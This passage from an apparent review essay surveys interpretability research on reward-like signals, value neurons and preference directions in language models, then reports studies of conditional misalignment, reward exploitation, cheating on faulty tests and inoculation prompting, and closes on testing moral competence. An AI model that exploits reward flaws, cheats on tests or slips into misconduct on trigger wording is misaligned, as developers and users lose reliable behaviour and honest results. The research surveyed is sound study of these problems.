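A language model without a critic might still have learned to compute something like value estimates internally. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested this by having Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. The prompt told the model that it was an optimal reinforcement learning agent. In each episode it picked left or right, saw an apple or an orange, picked left or right again, and received points. The researchers did not train it on the game, but it could read the record of earlier episodes. It often found the best moves, while a smaller Llama model did about as well as chance.

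The team then analysed the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe it as a small number of active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match) with the TD errors of a simulated learner. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama played worse and its choices looked less like a TD learner's. Switching off a feature unrelated to TD errors did not make its choices look less like a TD learner's.

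Another of their experiments involved no rewards. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 words, and had to predict the next word. Some of its features correlated at up to 0.60 with the TD errors of a learner that predicts which words will turn up later. Switching off the best-matching feature cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent (the best possible was 25). So Llama appears to use TD-like signals for forecasts that have nothing to do with good and bad, as the robot with the light sensor did. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, and they don't yet know how the model computes these signals or whether other models have them.

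Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network needed fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer. They call these "value neurons". In one model, they set these neurons to zero in one layer at a time, trying four layers. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent, but only to 74.6 per cent when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Zeroing the value neurons had little effect on the model's answers to factual questions. They also found "dopamine neurons" that track how the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. In one example, such a neuron's activity dropped just as the model made a logical error.

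The forecasts were only modestly accurate. Before a model had written anything, its value neurons could be used to compare a question it would get right with one it would get wrong. They ranked the first higher about 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Question length alone achieved 62 per cent. Forecasting success is also not enough to count as evaluation. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they zeroed may include some with unusually large activity, and zeroing those could disrupt a model for other reasons.

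Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such signals. For an idealised learner that has found the best policy but still acts with some randomness,

log of an action's probability = (value estimate for the action − value estimate for the state) / τ

where τ sets the amount of randomness. If τ is 1 and the learner picks one token with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, its estimate for the first must be about 1.4 higher. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation and not as proof, and the formula holds only for a policy that is already the best one for some reward. A model that has only learned to predict text will complete "the cat sat on the" with "mat" because people often write that. By the formula, we would have to credit it with a high opinion of mats.

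### Preferences and characters

A preference affects what a model does, whereas a forecast may not. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched for representations of how favourable something is to a model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good would be evaluative in their sense, but representing it as cold would not. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, recorded which task each model chose to do, and calculated a preference score for each task. They found a direction in each model's internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, that predicted these scores. For new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

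The direction might have reflected only the tasks' topics, so the team compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. The harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower along the direction on average when Gemma acted as its usual assistant character, but 1.15 higher when a prompt made it play an evil character. A separate network that only encodes the text showed no reversal. The team also altered Gemma's activity, pushing it along the direction for one task and the opposite way for the other. Gemma then chose the first task about 99 per cent of the time, while pushing along a random direction had no effect.

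Gemma therefore seems to rank tasks when it chooses, and this direction is a good candidate for part of its deliberative standard. But the direction may not be an estimate of future reward, because the researchers fitted it to the model's choices and did not compare it with the rewards the model received in training. They could not steer Qwen's choices in the same way, and found that several different directions in a model can predict its preferences.

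Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a related pattern in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they report in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used its internal activity to find a direction for each emotion. They then asked which activity it would prefer in every possible pair from a set of 64, and rated the activities on the Elo scale used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

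Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower if they activated the "hostile" direction (−0.74). When the researchers added the "blissful" direction to the model's activations as it read about an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. They stress that these results don't imply that the model feels anything. They measured stated preferences, whereas Gilg and colleagues let the models carry out the tasks they chose.

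Neither study shows that training on reward produced these representations. Sofroniew and colleagues think that models probably learn about emotions in order to predict human writing, since a desperate character in a story acts differently from a calm one. A model later trained to write the part of an assistant can draw on what it has learned about people. Butlin, one of Gilg's co-authors, said in his talk that evaluative representations in language models look more like an effect of modelling characters than of reinforcement learning. The result with the evil character supports this view, because a prompt reversed Gemma's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks without any new reward. Demircan and colleagues say that Llama's TD-like features emerged although the model had only learned to predict text.

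Reward training could still help determine which character a model plays by default and what that character prefers. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen (trained it further) to be a sadist, the direction they had found for the ordinary assistant barely predicted the sadist's preferences. So training can change a model in ways that a prompt may not. Researchers could test what reward in particular contributes by looking for the same directions in one model before and after reinforcement learning.

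Even if these preferences come from modelling characters, they affect what happens when a language model sends emails or runs code. One might still say that the model evaluates nothing itself, just as a novelist can know what her villain wants without wanting it. The comparison is imperfect, because a novelist has aims of her own and doesn't act on the villain's. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences common to all the characters, as one might expect if a single agent were playing them, and found no clear sign of any. If a language model judges by a standard, the standard may belong to the character, and a user can replace it with a one-sentence prompt.

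### One reward, two lessons

The way a model understands its role can also affect what it learns from a reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward also misbehaved in other ways. This other misconduct was reduced when the researchers described the exploits as acceptable during training.

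The exploit earned the same reward under both descriptions but fits a different character under each. A child who bluffs in a card game learns something different from a child who lies to her parents about her homework, even if both get what they want. So the reward function alone does not determine which norm, if any, a learner takes from its rewards.

Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a simple account of how it works. Suppose a model cheats on faulty tests 10 per cent of the time, and training rewards cheating until the model always cheats, a rise of 90 percentage points. If the developers instead tell it to cheat during training, and this instruction alone raises the rate to 80 per cent, training can add only 20 points. If that full increase remains when the developers remove the instruction, the model will cheat 30 per cent of the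 time. Consistent with this account, instructions that brought out more bad behaviour before training tended to leave less of it afterwards.

This explanation doesn't require the model to understand permission, since training has less to change. If the model had learned a norm such as "cheat only when the user allows it", its behaviour should depend on whether a prompt gives permission. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper with the same title, describes models that learned from insecure code while a prompt told them they were a malicious, evil assistant. They rarely misbehaved without such a prompt. But the prompt "You write insecure code" brought back some of the misconduct, and so did "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the original instruction could trigger misconduct even when they meant the opposite. This behaviour looks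 more like a habit tied to certain wording than a norm about permission.

These experiments mostly trained models on examples rather than rewards. Misconduct was less common, but still occurred, when the model wrote the examples itself or when they included reasoning, as they probably would in reinforcement learning. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though it only partly protects against reward exploitation.

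### Testing moral competence

Ordinary tests can miss such habits. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation. The model gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 25 per cent of the time when prompted to format its answers like code.

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An article from UAB, one co-author's university, uses the example of relying on a model to allocate organ transplants. Haas and colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably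 at scale.

A tester could vary a transplant patient's chance of survival, which should affect the decision, and then the patient's name, which should not. Haas and colleagues recommend a suite of adversarial and confirmatory tests. They warn that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some not moral, whose relevance changes with the context. A model used around the world also serves people who disagree about morality, so a single list of correct answers is not enough.

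*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2025) defines competence less strictly, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a model might do from habit. It too finds significant shortcomings in existing tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that such tests may not properly assess the moral reasoning that real use requires. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark that examines a model's moral reasoning as well as its conclusions. This should reveal more than a verdict does, but the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

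Researchers could check this by measuring the model's internal activity while they test it. If a model that advises on transplants had a preference direction like Gemma's, they could see whether changing a patient's chance of survival shifted the model's activity along that direction, and whether changing the patient's name did too. They would also need to know what else could shift activity along it. Gilg and colleagues controlled Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks by pushing its activity along its preference direction, and this worked about as well when one task was harmful as when both were harmless.
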